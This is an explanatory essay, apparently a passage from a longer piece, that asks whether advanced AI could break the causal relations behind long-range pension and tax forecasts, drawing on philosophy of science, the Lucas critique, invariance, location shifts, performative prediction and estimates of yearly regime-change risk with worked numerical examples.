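# Could advanced AI make causal forecasts based on the present unreliable?

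## What a causal forecast assumes and what an epistemic rupture would be

A long-range forecast estimates conditions decades ahead. Governments use such forecasts to plan pensions, power grids, military equipment and anything else that takes a generation to build or pay off. A causal forecast is based on a model of what causes what (more retirees per worker means higher contributions, for instance), so it is reliable only if those causes keep operating roughly as they have so far. Some writers argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of fields, would end that regularity and undermine most forecasts that depend on it. Others expect AI to extend trends already under way, as electricity and computers did.

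A pension authority setting contribution rates in 2026 has to take a view on this. People who are 31 today will turn 65 around 2060, and what they should pay now depends on what wages, employment and lifespans will be by then. Waiting for better information also costs money. A navy ordering a submarine that will still be in service in 2060 faces much the same problem, but its planners also have to guess about an adversary.

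### Three ways to forecast 2060

The authority's actuaries could use trend extrapolation, which continues a measured past pattern without modelling its causes. They would plot contributions over the last forty years, extend the curve and read off the figure for 2060. AI researchers also extrapolate trends. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, tracks the length of task that a model completes on half its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a human professional. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the American research organisation RAND (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), reports that this length doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Forecasters can extend that trend without a theory of why the length doubles, but the trend alone gives them no warning of a plateau or a breakthrough.

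Forecasters can also ask experts, who can take account of things that no dataset records, but experts' answers depend on how the question is worded. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for an even chance of machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047. For the full automation of labour, it was 2116. Some of that 69-year gap may be real, since firms would have to deploy the machines after they were built. But Sarma and colleagues cite the gap as a framing effect, and it's hard to believe that the respondents expected deployment to take 69 years.

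A causal model makes the reasoning explicit. Here is a stripped-down one for the pension authority, with invented numbers. Let Y be national output, α the share of output that goes to workers as wages, and c the contribution rate on wages. Then:

revenue = c × α × Y

With output at 100, a wage share of 0.6 and a contribution rate of 20%, the authority collects 12. If output doubles by 2060, it collects 24, and the actuaries can compare that with the number of retirees multiplied by the average pension.

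An actuary who uses this model assumes that its variables will still be meaningful in 2060, with wages, workers and retirees as today's statistics define them. The actuary also assumes that the relations between the variables will hold, so that α stays near 0.6 whatever happens to output. The third assumption is that someone can foresee the inputs, which is hard to justify even without AI because future output depends partly on inventions that nobody has made yet.

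Inputs can also respond to the forecast itself. Gordon Moore's observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at regular intervals became a shared target for the industry, and firms invested to keep pace with it because they expected competitors to do so. Sarma and colleagues expect AGI forecasts to work similarly, attracting money and talent when they are optimistic and possibly slowing development when they are not.

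Forecasters have built causal models of AI progress too. Tom Davidson's 2023 model contains a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. Its output depends mostly on how fast the user thinks AI can take over researchers' work, so it can produce either a gradual transition or large gains within a few years. People can use the model to find where they disagree, which they can't do with a trend line, but it doesn't determine whose assumptions are right.

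### What AGI means and when it would matter

Some definitions of AGI compare a system with a typical worker, and others with the best professionals in each field. A related term, "transformative AI", refers to AI that causes changes as large as those of the Industrial Revolution. That term is a poor fit for the question here because it assumes the answer. If AI only counts as transformative once it has transformed the economy, it cannot arrive and leave the pension forecast intact. A definition based on capability leaves open whether the forecast would still hold.

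Sarma and colleagues separate three stages. A capability exists when some system first has it, probably inside the company that built it. Deployment comes when firms put the capability into widely used products and workflows. Societal transformation begins when it measurably affects productivity, labour markets, national security or relations between states. The gaps between stages can be long. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after the first adoption of electricity. The gaps may be shorter for software, which spreads through the cloud (ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months), and a sufficiently capable system might help with its own deployment. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 could therefore both be right.

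Which stage matters depends on who is using the forecast. Pension revenue changes only after wages or employment change. The navy may have to worry earlier, since an adversary could use a dangerous capability long before it shows up in economic statistics.

As of December 2026, the strongest AI models work as agents, alone or in large teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. A year earlier, METR had estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, then one of the strongest models, could handle tasks that take people nearly five hours. AI now writes most of the leading laboratories' code and does a growing share of their research. In November 2026 it was instrumental in proving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that dates from 1859. More than a billion people use AI. Capability is therefore far advanced and deployment is well under way. Most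 of the argument about 2060 concerns the third stage.

### Where the language of rupture comes from

The idea that knowledge can break with its own past comes largely from French philosophy of science. In the 1930s, Gaston Bachelard held that scientific thought begins with a rupture from everyday experience and received opinion. Kingston University's *Epistemological Break* gives the example of fire, which people experience as heat and light but chemists explain as oxidation, a process nobody experiences directly. Bachelard wrote of "ruptures", while the more famous term "epistemological break" comes from Louis Althusser, who used it in the 1960s to separate what he saw as Marx's mature science from the ideology of Marx's youth.

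Fire, however, burned the same way before and after chemists understood it. An innkeeper in 1700 could forecast how long a log would last, and the discovery of oxidation didn't make that forecast less reliable. Only people's knowledge of fire changed, and it improved. *The Age of Rupture*, a chapter on this tradition, calls such scientific change "discontinuous but progressive." Bachelard's idea gives very little support to people who expect AI to make forecasts unreliable, because they are mostly claiming something close to the reverse, that the world will change and existing knowledge of it will get worse.

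François Regnault, a member of the circle around Althusser, remarked that nobody can be inside a break, only before or after it. This limits historians less, because they can study a break after it happens. Forecasters are always before the break, if there is one, and this literature gives them only a warning that it may not be visible beforehand.

Michel Foucault took the idea of discontinuity from Bachelard by way of Georges Canguilhem, a historian of biology. An "episteme," in his usage, is a system of thought whose unspoken rules limit what people in a given period and field can think. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Michel Foucault* (2003) explains that, for Foucault, Renaissance scholars understood knowledge as resemblance between things, whereas philosophers from Descartes to Kant understood it as representation, as a map represents roads. But Foucault's early method, which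 he called archaeology, only compared periods and could not explain what caused the transition between them, so it doesn't help predict the next one. Foucault later stopped using the term "episteme."

His later work on power applies better here. *Discipline and Punish* (1975) treats the examination, of a pupil or a patient for example, as a practice that finds out the truth about people and controls them at the same time. The encyclopedia summarizes this as "in knowing we control and in controlling we know". Examinations leave records, from which officials construct categories, averages and norms. A pension authority's variables originate in a similar way. Tax offices and employers record who is an "employee" or a "retiree" because they administer people under those categories. If AI changed who administers whom, and on what basis, the categories could fall out of use, and so would forecasts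 that depend on them. This extends Foucault's argument beyond what he wrote, but it at least identifies a mechanism.

Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) is the source most English-speaking readers will know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* describes normal science as relying on a "paradigm", which supplies scientists with puzzles and the tools for solving them. Puzzles that resist solution ("anomalies") can lead to a crisis, and a revolution follows if a rival paradigm takes over. Kuhn also claimed that work under different paradigms is "incommensurable", which roughly means that it lacks a common measure. He softened this picture late in his career, when he moved towards an evolutionary account of science, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas S. Kuhn (1922—1996)* describes.

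Kuhn wrote about communities of scientists, so his terms apply most naturally to the people making the forecasts. Sarma and colleagues suggest that AGI forecasting may be in what Kuhn called a pre-paradigmatic state, in which practitioners don't agree on what counts as evidence. In *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), Georgetown University political scientists Fisher and Severini apply the same label to attempts to predict the future of technology from the whole of human history. The label seems fair in both cases, but it's a weak reason to expect a break in how the world works, since forecasters can be confused about something whose causes are stable.

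### Three kinds of change

The pension model helps to pin down what would have to happen for forecasts to fail.

Suppose AI raises growth, and output in 2060 is 1,000 instead of 200. This is a parameter change, meaning that an input has moved far outside its past range but the relations between the variables have stayed the same. The revenue forecast of 24 is badly wrong, but the model gives the correct revenue, 120, when the correct output is entered. The actuaries could have kept their model and changed only their guess about growth.

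Now suppose output doubles as they predicted, but machines do much of the work and the wage share falls from 0.6 to 0.3. Revenue is 20% of 0.3 times 200, which is 12. That is no more than the authority collected before, and half what the model predicted. This is a structural break, where the relation between output and revenue has changed, so a model fitted to old data errs even with the right inputs.

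A more careful actuary might have treated the wage share as an input from the start, and the same event would then count as a parameter change. Whether something is a structural break therefore depends partly on what the modeller treated as an input and what as fixed, and some breaks that sound alarming may only show that a model was too simple. But the modeller has to know in advance which fixed numbers to let vary, because a model in which everything can vary cannot forecast anything.

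A conceptual break goes further because the variables themselves stop referring to anything stable, so no correction to α will help. If by 2060 most people lived on a mixture of part-time work, public transfers and dividends from AI-run firms, and moved in and out of paid work until they were 90, the question "How many workers will there be per retiree?" would have no clear answer.

An epistemic rupture is a structural or conceptual break wide enough to undermine most forecasts built on earlier experience. A parameter change doesn't count, however large it is. A narrower break can leave some forecasts intact. For example, everyone who will be 65 in 2060 was born by 1995, so a forecast of their number needs only death rates and migration. It could easily survive a revolution in the labour market, but a revolution in medicine could undermine it by changing death rates.

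Writers who use the word often move between these meanings without saying so. In *Why AI Is A Philosophical Rupture*, an interview with the magazine *Noema*, Tobias Rees means a conceptual break. He argues that since the 1630s Europeans have understood themselves by sharply distinguishing humans, who have intelligence and an inner life, from machines, which have neither, and that concepts such as agency, creativity and freedom depend on this distinction. He calls AI an "epochal rupture" because, in his view, deep-learning systems fit neither category.

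He may well be right about that, but the claim is about how people understand themselves. The Rockefeller Foundation's *Tobias Rees on AI's Potential to Explore New Types of Intelligence* makes the broader claim that AI creates new realities that people can neither understand nor navigate with their old concepts. Navigating those realities means acting in them, and the argument from the human–machine distinction doesn't by itself show that the old concepts would fail there. Pension forecasts have never needed a theory of the inner life, but they do need "wage" to keep its meaning, and whether it will is a separate question.

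The preprint *Artificial Generative Intelligence (AGI) as the End of Theory* describes AGI as a different kind of "epistemological rupture," in which scientists give up explanation for simulation. The worry is that machines will predict well without anybody understanding why. This is a serious worry about science, but it is nearly the opposite of the claim that forecasts will fail, because the preprint attributes unparalleled predictive accuracy to AGI's simulations.

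The slide can also start from a growth curve. Fisher and Severini reconstruct an argument of this kind from Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who went on to run Microsoft's AI division. In their account, he starts from the exponential improvement of computer hardware, treats it as one case of a general pattern, expects the pattern to continue indefinitely, and ends with runaway growth that people can barely understand or control. Getting from a continuing trend to a failure of understanding requires an argument that sufficiently fast growth changes the relations between things or the categories people use for them, and the growth curve alone doesn't provide that argument.

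### Who expects a transformation, and who has to prove it

Fisher and Severini sort the people in this debate by whether they expect AI to transform society and by how much uncertainty they allow. Strong transformationalists regard the change as inevitable. Vernor Vinge, the science-fiction writer and computer scientist behind the idea of a technological "singularity", is the clearest example, and the group also includes the inventor Ray Kurzweil and OpenAI's Sam Altman. Weak transformationalists consider the change likely. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, for example, thinks it depends on current trends continuing and on superintelligence being technically feasible, and grants that neither is certain.

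Weak skeptics also try to measure technological progress over very long periods, but they reject the transformationalists' models. Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis, for example, have long disputed whether progress follows an exponential or an S-shaped curve. Strong skeptics doubt that anyone can usefully forecast technology that far ahead. The philosopher Margaret Boden takes this view, and the economist Daron Acemoglu, who deliberately limited his estimate of AI's economic impact to ten years, comes close to it.

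People's positions on this map do not line up neatly with their views on whether causal forecasts will fail. Those most convinced that AI will change everything are also the most confident long-range forecasters in the debate; Kurzweil, for example, puts the singularity in the mid-2040s. The strong skeptics, who expect much less of AI, have the least faith in forecasts for 2060. So a person can fully accept the transformationalist thesis and still think the future is predictable, or think 2060 is unpredictable for reasons unrelated to AI.

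Fisher and Severini trace the four positions to three questions: whether a non-biological intelligence can exist and people would recognise it, over what span of time it makes sense to predict technology, and what shape technological development will take. They answer the third by comparing the growth of innovations with the growth of bottlenecks, the obstacles that hold innovation up. If bottlenecks grow faster, technology stagnates. If the two grow at the same pace, progress is steady. If innovations grow faster, each one makes the next easier, which leads to a singularity. Even a singularity need not be a rupture in the sense defined above, because growth could accelerate along a known curve while wages, prices and pensions kept their old relations to one another.

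Because none of the three questions can be answered with a scientific proof, Fisher and Severini conclude that the dispute is less about AI than about the philosophy of history: whether history has a direction, and whether long patterns in it can be trusted. This seems partly right, since Sarma and colleagues also find that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, reach very different conclusions. But they trace much of the disagreement to questions that evidence can help answer, such as whether larger models keep improving on unfamiliar tasks and what share of AI research AI systems carry out. A philosophy of history may explain why people disagreed in 2010, but it is a less convincing explanation of why they would keep disagreeing as the measurements come in.

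Fisher and Severini argue that to justify believing AGI is on the horizon, transformationalists must show that non-biological intelligence is feasible and identifiable, that the historical process stays much the same over the long term, and that technology will keep progressing exponentially. The strong version of the belief requires certainty about all of these. They also distrust the expert surveys behind the weak version. About 68% of respondents to the surveys Bostrom used came from conferences the pollsters had run, and the more recent survey had a response rate of 31%. They think it is dangerous to leave the belief unexamined, because governments and companies that think AGI is inevitable will race to build it and may bring it about by doing so.

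Fisher and Severini, who finished their text in January 2025, relied on several reasons to expect AI to slow down. One was Acemoglu's argument that where there is no good information on the desired outcome, models learn from how people behave, and "learning from humans will not lead to better than human performance". A proof of the Riemann hypothesis is better-than-human performance, since people had been trying to find one for more than a century and a half. The argument has therefore failed as a general reason to think AI will stop at the human level, though it may still hold for management or design, where one often can't check whether an answer is right, as one can in mathematics.

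Another reason was "model collapse", in which models trained on the output of earlier models degrade. Researchers have demonstrated this under some conditions, but the leading models kept improving quickly through 2025 and 2026, even as AI-written text spread across the internet they learn from.

Their evidence that ideas are getting harder to find has held up better. They cite an estimate that research productivity halves about every 13 years, so research effort has to double in that time to keep progress steady. Human researchers can't keep doubling their effort forever. AI systems that do research might sustain that growth or far exceed it, but results in mathematics and coding don't show that the same will happen in cancer research or agriculture, where experiments take time and the bottlenecks may be physical.

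The burden of proof on someone who forecasts AGI is lighter than it was, and parts of it look misplaced. A forecaster who expects AGI within ten years needs only a handful of recent trends to last a little longer, not the historical process to stay the same over the long term. AGI by 2060 doesn't require exponential progress throughout, since much slower progress from today's level could be enough. Whether a machine can be "really" intelligent matters even less, because AGI is defined by the work a machine does, and a machine that does that work will affect wages whether or not philosophers call it intelligent. Anyone who says the outcome is certain still bears as heavy a burden as before, and nothing that has happened since January 2025 could meet it.

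Fisher and Severini don't discuss something else that anyone who claims forecasts will fail must show, which is that AI would break the relations those forecasts rely on. Showing that AGI is likely, or even that it will transform society, isn't enough. The pension authority has to defend its assumptions too. An actuary who assumes the wage share will stay at 0.6 until 2060 has in effect chosen one possible future, usually without arguing for it. If that actuary sees even a one-in-five chance of AGI by 2045, the 0.6 needs a defence, and forty years of data support it only if AI doesn't change whatever kept the share at that level.

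## How a change in underlying relations defeats a causal forecast

A finance ministry that taxes labour income can forecast its revenue with much the same arithmetic as the pension authority:

income tax revenue = tax rate × labour share × output

Suppose the tax rate is 0.25, the labour share (also called the wage share) is 0.6 and output is 100, so the ministry collects 0.25 × 0.6 × 100 = 15 today. If output grows by 2% a year for 20 years, it reaches about 149 and revenue is about 22. If AI raises growth to 10% a year, output reaches about 673 and revenue about 101. A forecast of 22 would then be far too low, but the formula would still work because only a parameter, the growth rate, has changed.

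If the labour share also falls to 0.3, revenue is only about 50, while the old relation still predicts 101 even when given the correct output. The difference is the conditional forecast error, the error that remains when a model is given the true values of its inputs. It is a better sign of a failed relation than the ordinary forecast error, in which an error in the inputs can offset an error in the relation. With growth of 5.6% a year and a labour share of 0.3, the ministry would collect about 22, as forecast, and officials who checked only the total would think their model had worked.

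The formula doesn't explain why the labour share would stay at 0.6 or change. To explain that, forecasters need an account of what determines the share.

### Why estimated relations move

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas criticised the way economists compared policies. They estimated from past data how much people consumed and invested, held those estimates fixed, and simulated a different policy. But the estimates summarised decisions people had made while expecting the old policy. Under a new policy, people expect different things and decide differently, so the estimates change too. Economists call this argument the Lucas critique.

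One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. The economists Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated the effects of such measures by assuming that firms saw every tax change as permanent. But governments used the credit to fight recessions, and wanted firms to see it as temporary so that they would buy while it lasted. Lucas calculated that a credit firms expect to be brief could raise their desired stock of equipment about seven times as much as a permanent one. In a more realistic case, with the credit off for five years on average and then on for one, the ratio was about 4.5, so an economist could be wrong by that much even with perfect data.

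Another example is the Phillips curve, the observed tendency of inflation to go with lower unemployment and higher output. In Lucas's account, a seller sees her own price rise but can't tell at once whether other prices are rising too. She assumes that her goods have become somewhat more valuable, so she produces more. If prices usually rise by 2% a year, a surprise rise of 4% increases output. But if a government noticed this and aimed for 4% every year, it would get no extra output once sellers came to expect 4%.

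Both examples concern government policy, whereas AI is a technology. Lucas allowed in a footnote that technological change also makes estimates drift, and thought a random walk, in which each value equals the last plus a random step, probably describes that drift well. Drift of that kind would rarely halve the labour share. If the share typically moves one percentage point a year in a random direction, after 20 years it will typically be about 4.5 points from where it started. A fall of 30 points would be nearly seven times that, so anyone who expects one needs to identify a specific mechanism.

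His reasoning does suggest one. Whether a firm hires a person depends on what else it could buy. The 0.6 summarises millions of hiring decisions that managers made when no machine could do most office work. If an AI agent could do that work for a tenth of the cost, the same managers with the same motives would decide differently.

Lucas also explained why a good record in short-term forecasting is little evidence of long-term reliability. Forecasters kept adjusting their models to fit the latest data, so their forecasts for the next few quarters stayed accurate even as the underlying estimates drifted. Over decades the drift accumulates, and Lucas pointed out that short-term errors can be small even when uncertainty about the long run is unlimited. A ministry that has forecast next year's revenue well for 30 years therefore has little reason to trust its forecast for 2060.

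His remedy was to estimate how behaviour itself varies with the policy in force. This can work when people understand the new policy and economists know how they understand it, which is plausible for a tax reform announced in advance. It's hard to see how anyone could meet those conditions for AGI. Still, the critique shows only that relations can change, not how much they change in general. Keynesian economists disputed that the critique explained the rise of both inflation and unemployment in the 1970s, the episode that made it famous.

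### Which relations survive

Some relations hold through more changes than others. In the 1940s the Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo illustrated this with a car. A driver on a flat, dry road could measure exactly how pressure on the accelerator relates to top speed, and could drive successfully by that relation until some working part of the car changed. The laws of friction and thermodynamics would hold whatever happened to the car, and Haavelmo called relations like these more "autonomous".

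Philosophers now tend to speak of invariance. Woodward (2000), in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, calls a relation invariant if it would continue to hold under interventions, which are roughly experimental changes to one variable that can affect another only through the first. Low barometer readings go with storms, but nailing the needle to "low" doesn't cause a storm, so that relation isn't invariant. Invariance comes in degrees, and a relation that holds only for a limited period or within a limited domain can still explain what happens there. The ministry therefore has to say under which changes the 0.6 would still hold, but it doesn't have to show that 0.6 is a law of nature.

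AI could change some parts of the formula much more easily than others. Revenue equals the tax rate times taxable labour income because the tax code defines it that way, and AI can't change that unless legislators rewrite the code. The 0.6 depends on wages, machine prices, bargaining power and the mix of industries, and a change in any of them could move it. It may also depend on something more stable, such as the tendency of firms to choose the cheaper of two ways to do the same job. An economist who knew the future cost and abilities of AI might be able to forecast the labour share from that tendency even after the 0.6 no longer held.

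Past data can't show how fragile the 0.6 is. Haavelmo noted that a factor could have a great influence yet leave no trace in the data because it hardly varied during the period they cover. In the second half of the twentieth century, no firm could buy general-purpose reasoning from a machine, so labour statistics from those decades contain almost no information about what firms do when they can buy it for a few dollars an hour.

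The computer scientists Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, worked out formally when a causal finding from one setting applies in another. Their simplest case is a medical trial in Los Angeles whose results doctors want to use in New York, where people are older on average. With some invented numbers, suppose the treatment cures 10% of young patients and 30% of old ones. If 70% of people in Los Angeles are young, the average there is 16%. If only half of New Yorkers are, the researchers can reweight the results and predict 20%:

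effect in New York = sum over age groups of (effect in that group in Los Angeles × that group's share in New York)

This holds only if the treatment works equally well at a given age in both cities, and the age figures can't establish that. Pearl and Bareinboim then replace age with language skills, which are only correlated with age. The Los Angeles average needs adjusting if New Yorkers differ in language skills because they are older, but not if they are no older and learn languages earlier. The two cases can produce identical statistics, so researchers need causal knowledge from elsewhere to tell them apart. They draw a diagram of the causes and mark every mechanism that might differ between the two places. The unmarked mechanisms allow findings to carry over, so nothing carries over if researchers have to mark them all.

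A long-range forecaster is in a similar position, with 2026 as Los Angeles and 2060 as New York. Someone who claims an epistemic rupture is saying that forecasters should mark most of the diagram, and needs to give a reason for each mark. Pearl and Bareinboim observe that researchers find it safer to list threats to a generalisation than to state the assumptions that would justify it, because listing threats looks prudent. People forecasting the effects of AI face the same temptation. They also lack data that the doctors have. The doctors can look up the ages of New Yorkers, but nobody can survey the population of 2060, so a forecaster has to guess some of the figures even if all the mechanisms hold.

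### Why a shift in an average does the most damage

In *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts*, Clements and Hendry (2010) assume that every economic forecasting model is wrong in ways its users don't know about. Most of these faults cause little systematic error. The serious exception is a "location shift", a change in the average around which a variable moves.

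To see why, suppose the labour share wobbles around 0.6 and closes half of any gap each year. The ministry's model is then:

next year's share = 0.6 + 0.5 × (this year's share − 0.6)

Now the true average falls to 0.3 and the share settles there. Each year the model forecasts a share of 0.45 for the next year, but the share stays at 0.3. With output at 673, the ministry expects revenue of 76 and collects 50, so its forecasts are always too high. If the average had instead stayed at 0.6 but the share had begun to close only a quarter of the gap each year, the forecasts would have been a little too high in some years and a little too low in others, and the errors would have roughly averaged out.

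The British website Economics Observatory discusses errors of this systematic kind in five-year productivity forecasts like those of Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility. Forecasters can reduce these errors with cruder methods. If the ministry assumed that next year's share would equal this year's, it would be wrong once and then roughly right. But that works only after the shift has appeared in the data. No method protects a forecast from a later shift, and a forecast for 2060 leaves 34 years in which one could happen.

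VoxEU's *Why DSGEs crash during crises* distinguishes two kinds of unpredictability. "Intrinsic" unpredictability is a random draw from a known distribution, like the throw of a fair die. "Extrinsic" unpredictability arises when the distribution itself changes without warning, as if someone had swapped the die. DSGE models, which simulate a whole economy of forward-looking households and firms, were partly economists' answer to Lucas. Hendry (2017), in *Imperfect Knowledge, Unpredictability and the Failures of Modern Macroeconomics*, argues that unforeseen shifts in the distribution invalidate the models' mathematics, because households and firms can't foresee the shifts either. A model that assumes people's expectations are right on average will therefore fail when such a shift makes those expectations wrong.

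### If "labour income" loses its meaning

All these calculations assume that the labour share can be measured. A woman in 2046 might own a small company in which AI agents do nearly all the work, direct them for two hours a day and pay herself a dividend. Statisticians could count that dividend either as labour income or as a return on her capital. In an economy full of such people, the labour share could be 0.6 under one convention and 0.3 under the other. With output at 673, the old relation would then be either exactly right or wrong by half, depending only on the convention used.

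A milder version of the problem already exists for self-employed people, such as a plumber whose income comes partly from his work and partly from his van. Statisticians use conventions to divide such income between labour and capital, which is tolerable while these cases are a modest part of the total. If they became typical, the convention would determine the measured labour share. It would then make little sense to ask what would happen to revenue if the labour share fell by a tenth, because nobody could say what change in the world the question described. Woodward makes a related point with a variable whose values are trout, kitten and raven. Nobody has a coherent idea of turning a raven into a kitten, so nobody can ask what doing so would cause.

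The ministry could still ask how much money it will collect, because revenue is a sum in a bank account and remains meaningful when "labour income" no longer is. But forecasters would need a new model with different variables, and at first they would have very little data to fit it to.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

People also react to forecasts, as chipmakers did when they made Moore's law their target. AGI timelines could steer investment in the same way. Sarma and colleagues point out that such forecasts may also provoke regulation that changes the course of development. They add that AI forecasters and laboratories share social networks and incentives, so forecasts that agree may contain the same mistake.

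In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that any authoritative economic forecast would change what people did and so invalidate itself (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023, *Performative Prediction*). In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that this was too pessimistic.

Suppose the ministry publishes a forecast of the labour share in 20 years, and firms automate more when the forecast is low, because they expect their competitors to automate. Let s be the published figure and R(s) the share that results:

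R(s) = 0.15 + 0.6 × s

If the ministry publishes 0.6, the share is 0.51. If it publishes 0.51, the share is 0.456. But if it publishes 0.375, the share is 0.375, so the forecast comes true even after everyone has reacted to it. Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon proved that at least one such forecast exists whenever the outcome lies within fixed limits and responds to the forecast without jumps. On a graph of outcome against forecast, the outcome is a continuous line from the left edge of a square to the right edge, so it has to meet the diagonal, where forecast and outcome are equal.

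The condition about jumps matters in politics. Suppose parliament has promised to restrict automation if the published forecast falls below 0.4. The restrictions would keep the share at 0.6, and without them it will fall to 0.3. A forecast of 0.3 would be wrong because it triggers the restrictions, and a forecast of 0.6 would be wrong because it doesn't. No published figure can be right, even though the ministry's economists understand the situation perfectly.

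Computer scientists now study this problem as "performative prediction". *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes a loop in which people fit a model to data, use it, and thereby change the data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's account of the field includes a theorem by Juan Perdomo and colleagues (2020), which states that refitting the model repeatedly will lead to a stable result if the error measure is well behaved and people react weakly enough. The ministry's example meets a simple version of that condition. Each new forecast is 60% as far from 0.375 as the one before, so the revisions get smaller. If firms reacted more than one-for-one, the revisions would grow.

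There may be more than one stable forecast, and a stable forecast may not be a good one. If investors expected AGI in 2035, they might fund it well enough to arrive then, and if they expected it in 2070, they might fund it so little that it took until then. Either belief could come true, so facts about chips and algorithms wouldn't be enough to determine the date. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable forecasts to echo chambers, since the data people see never contradict them. They also distinguish learning, in which a forecaster describes the world more accurately, from steering, in which the forecaster makes the world more like the forecast. An AI company that announces a date for AGI and spends billions to meet it is at least partly steering.

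*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that forecasters can always find, without excessive computation, predictions that pass strict statistical tests of validity even though they influence outcomes. But these predictions aren't always desirable. For example, a forecast of mass unemployment would score very well if it came true because it had discouraged young people from training.

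People's reactions to a forecast can complicate forecasting without defeating it, because the mathematics treats the reaction, R, as fixed. If R stays the same, a ministry can learn it and allow for it. AI could make that harder if automated traders and purchasing agents replaced managers in responding to forecasts, because R would then be another relation estimated under conditions that no longer held.

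### The yearly chance of leaving the old regime

These arguments explain how a forecast could fail but don't give a probability that it will. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) does estimate one, as part of examining whether faster science does more good than harm. To project the benefits of science, Clancy, then a research fellow at the foundation Open Philanthropy, had to decide how long past trends would remain a guide. He called the period in which they do the current "epistemic regime". The world might leave it through explosive growth, human extinction or nuclear war, or because nobody could tell any longer whether a policy helped.

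Clancy put the chance of leaving at about 2% a year. Most of this, 1.6%, is for transformative AGI. Members of an Open Philanthropy panel had put the probability of AGI by 2043 at between about 10% and about 45%, and 1.6% a year adds up to 27.5% over 20 years, the middle of that range. Another 0.3% is for a major economic break. The economist Thomas Philippon had found one break in the productivity trend since the industrial revolution, in the 1930s, and Clancy dates the start of that period to 1700, which gives one break in roughly 300 years. A single event is very little evidence, and the true rate could easily be several times higher or lower. The last 0.08%, which Clancy derived from estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, is for extinction from causes other than AI.

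If the regime has a 2% chance of ending each year, it lasts t years with probability 0.98 to the power t. This probability is 0.67 for 20 years and 0.36 for 50. For the 34 years to 2060 it is 0.50, so there would be an even chance that past trends still help with the pension authority's forecast.

Clancy also considered lower figures. Answers from a large forecasting tournament implied 0.05% to 0.7% a year, which he thought too low, partly because the relevant questions covered only catastrophes and economic growth above 15%. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, used 1.4% for a related purpose. Clancy's 2% is a cautious assumption chosen for his own question, not a precise prediction.

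Forecasters now expect AGI sooner than they did then. Sarma and colleagues report that prediction markets and models of growth in computing power now centre on the 2030s, and that Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, had moved his estimate back to about 2030. If the median date is M years away and the yearly risk is constant, that risk is 1 − 0.5^(1/M). The table below applies this formula from 2026, keeps Clancy's 0.38% for the other causes, and includes both answers from the 2023 survey of AI researchers.

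| Median date for AGI | Total yearly risk | Regime survives 20 years | Survives to 2060 | Survives 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clancy's original estimate | 2% | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 2116 (survey, full automation of labour) | 1.1% | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| 2047 (survey, machines better at every task) | 3.6% | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| 2035 (middle of the 2030s) | 7.8% | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 2030 (Kokotajlo) | 16% | 0.03 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |

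The chance of reaching 2060 under the old regime is 0.68 or 0.29, depending on which of the survey's two questions one uses. With a median of 2035, the chance is close to zero.

The small numbers at the bottom depend heavily on assuming a constant yearly risk. The risk probably does change, if only because people don't know how hard AGI is and will learn as they go. Suppose AGI is equally likely to be fairly easy, with a yearly risk of 15%, or very hard, with a yearly risk of 0.5%. The risk in the first year is then 7.75%, almost the same as in the 2035 row. But if 15 years pass without AGI, the hard case becomes much more likely and the yearly risk falls to about 1.7%. The chance of reaching 2060 without AGI is 0.42, whereas a constant 7.75% would give 0.06. The risk could also rise for a while, for instance if AI systems took over more of AI research.

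Clancy's method also treats the arrival of transformative AGI as the end of the regime, although deployment could take years and the tax relation might survive even that. With the 2035 median and its constant risk, the chance that the relation lasts until 2060 rises from 0.06 to 0.20 if AGI takes 15 years after its arrival to affect the labour share. If there is also only an even chance that AGI breaks the relation at all, it rises to 0.54, slightly above the figure from Clancy's original 2%. For a ministry planning for 2060, the length of the delay and the chance of a break matter at least as much as the date of AGI, and surveys of AI timelines don't provide either.

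## Why new discoveries and greater intelligence might be unpredictable

Clancy's method assumes that forecasters can at least put a probability on the old regime ending. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict the course of history, because nobody can predict what people will discover. Vernor Vinge later argued that people can't foresee what a mind smarter than their own will do, which is a different reason to expect forecasts to fail.

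### Popper's argument

Popper's target in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) was historicism, his name for the belief that history develops by laws towards a fixed end. He took Marx to be a leading example. The blogger naimisha_forest, in *Can we predict the future course of history?*, quotes the outline of the argument from the book's preface. Its core has three steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
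2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

Some readers object that Marx described tendencies and didn't think them inevitable. If so, Popper was wrong to call him a historicist. But as the libertarian website Mises Wire points out, Popper's argument doesn't mention Marx's doctrines and so doesn't depend on them.

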